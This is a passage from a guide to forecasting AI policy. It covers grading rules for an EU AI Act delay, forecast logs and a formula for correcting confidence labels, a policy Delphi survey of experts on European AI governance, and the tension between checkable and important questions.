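| Confidence rating | Low. There are few comparable laws, and the result depends on which ones are included. |
| What would change it | A formal proposal for a delay would raise it to about 80%. If there is no proposal by the end of September 2027, it will fall below 5%. |
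| Review dates | 3 May 2027, just after several standards are due, and 1 October 2027 |
| Grading rule | "Yes" if a law published in the Official Journal and in force by 2 December 2027 sets a later start date for at least five of the eight areas in Annex III. Otherwise "no". Longer grace periods, narrower definitions, transfers to other laws and weak enforcement do not count. |

The company should start work in January, since 25% is far below its threshold of 67%. A forecaster who started from the recent laws and ended at 50% would give the same advice. Forecasters should check whether a different estimate would change the advice before they spend another week refining it.

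The review date, in the second row from the bottom of the table, is easy to neglect. Without it, a reader who finds the scan in August 2027 may plan around a number that the author abandoned in May.

### Log everything and let outsiders grade it

The log should include every estimate, with its date and reasons, even those the author later replaced. Scoring only the last estimate, made close to the deadline, would overstate the author's accuracy.

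A separate check every three months can find what the scan missed. Someone who didn't write the scan lists all the new binding measures on AI from the official journals of the places it covers, then marks whether each was on the forecast list, on the watch list, among the rejected candidates or nowhere in the scan. The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have appeared in such a log within weeks. The log will still leave out informal pressure on companies, which may have just as much effect.

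Outsiders should then grade the forecasts without seeing the labels. The scores will take several years to show whether the labels work, but the log is useful sooner, because even one bad miss can reveal a source that nobody was reading.

### When to correct another author's label

Horizon scanners often borrow estimates from other publications and may want to adjust them. The Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious, while the officials in Friedman's survey were far too confident, so no single correction is safe to apply to every estimate. Any adjustment should be based on the track record of whoever made the estimate.

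A small record should change the label only a little. One simple method treats the stated probability as if it were worth ten past forecasts:

Corrected probability = (number that came true + 10 × stated probability) ÷ (number scored + 10)

Suppose an author says "high confidence" means 80%, and five of their ten earlier "high" forecasts came true. The corrected figure is (5 + 8) ÷ (10 + 10), or 65%. If 20 of 40 had come true, it would be 56%. The Takshashila Institution originally labelled four of its 2025 predictions "High" and later graded two of them fully accurate. If its label meant 80%, which the institute has never said, the corrected figure would be 71%.

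The ten in the formula is a judgement. A reader with good reason to trust the author's method could use 20, and a sceptic could use five. The record should also cover similar subjects and periods.

If an author has no track record, their confidence label deserves little weight, though their reasons may deserve a lot. If an unknown newsletter rates a second EU delay "highly likely", the scanner should check whether it gives facts that their own 25% estimate didn't account for, such as a leaked draft. If it doesn't, the estimate can stay almost the same. The scanner can also start a track record by writing down the newsletter's next ten predictions.

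### Scenarios and the policy Delphi

Scenarios can help with questions that are impractical to score. Nobody can write a good grading rule for whether the EU will regulate AI well, and a question about 2040 would take too long to score. The recruitment company might imagine that the EU breaks up the AI Act and moves its duties into a dozen other laws, then check whether its compliance work would still be useful. This can expose a fragile plan even if the scenario is unlikely.

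A policy Delphi is a version of the Delphi survey that maps how experts disagree instead of bringing them towards a shared answer. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, December 2025) reports one on European AI governance. The researchers invited 203 specialists in spring 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 people in all. In the first round, the experts rated statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for probability and once for desirability, and could explain their answers. The table shows the share who chose 4 or 5.

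| Statement | Likely | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation | 81% | 0% |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |
| Safety concerns will severely restrict larger and more capable models in the next few years | 9% | 48% |
| The EU's approach will hinder innovation and drive companies and talent abroad | 19% | 5% |

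The experts mostly expected less than they wanted. Any scanning team would benefit from asking forecasters both what they expect and what they want, because forecasters can then state their hopes separately instead of letting them influence the probability. Readers can also see what the forecasters would like to happen.

The survey answers can't replace forecasts, because a 4 on the scale has no agreed percentage and "robust" and "severely" have no grading rule. Ojanen and colleagues count the absence of safety restrictions on large models among the findings that events have confirmed. Then, in June 2026, US export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for less than three weeks. Readers could disagree about whether that was a severe restriction or a brief exception, and the survey has no rule for deciding.

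The panel was also small, so each answer moved a result by about five percentage points. It was one-sided too, with companies supplying only two responses in the first round and one in the second. This matters for findings such as the 80% opposition to continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Seven of the 19 people in the second round were new, and the organisers did not show the panel the first results in full, so we can't tell from the study whether discussion would have changed anyone's mind.

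The panel's ratings are most useful to a scanner for choosing what to forecast. When the panel rated what would keep the AI Act effective as technology changes, 84% said it was important for the authorities to have enough resources. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, came last of six options. A scanner who accepts these ratings would add forecasts of how many countries will have a working AI authority by a given date, or how many staff the EU's AI Office will employ. Most lists of AI predictions focus on new laws and omit such questions.

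### Whether checkable questions crowd out important ones

A scan written this way may drift towards whatever is easy to grade, and there is some evidence of this. Outside experts judged about 17% of a sample of Bosse and colleagues' machine-written questions to be answerable but trivial or uninteresting. The system also took many of its ideas from recent news articles, so its questions favoured current affairs over science and technology.

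Making an important question checkable can also narrow it. In the forum post *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, the first question written to forecast whether AI companies would keep their safety promises was about Anthropic alone. For the answer to be yes, the trust that oversees the company had to appoint as many board members as it was allowed to, including two with suitable technical expertise, and there had to be no credible reports that staff didn't know when the board could dismiss the chief executive. A company could meet these conditions and still break its safety promises.

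A second question in the post did cover broken promises, but its criteria heavily favored companies. Anthropic would count as breaking its promise to make theft of its models by certain attackers "unlikely" only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft was "not unlikely" and then did not try to improve security. A "no" under that rule would give little assurance that theft was unlikely.

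The separate watch list answers part of the objection. If the team chooses issues by importance before considering whether they can be graded, a serious but vague danger stays on the list. The team can then write several narrow forecasts for each issue. For safety promises, these might cover whether a company weakens its written policy, misses a published testing deadline or refuses an outside audit. Bad results on all three would be strong evidence of a problem, though no single result would be conclusive.

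If narrow questions don't capture what the author wants to predict, the author can name a panel in advance and ask it to answer the broad question at the deadline. For example, five outsiders might vote at the end of 2027 on whether the leading AI companies had substantially kept their promises. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's vote, including its biases, but the author couldn't change the deadline or the result.

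These remedies take time, so a small team that has to write grading rules will probably cover fewer issues. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the reader. An official looking for neglected dangers may prefer a long watch list with only a few forecasts, while the recruitment company would gain more from five well-made forecasts than from 50 issues to watch.
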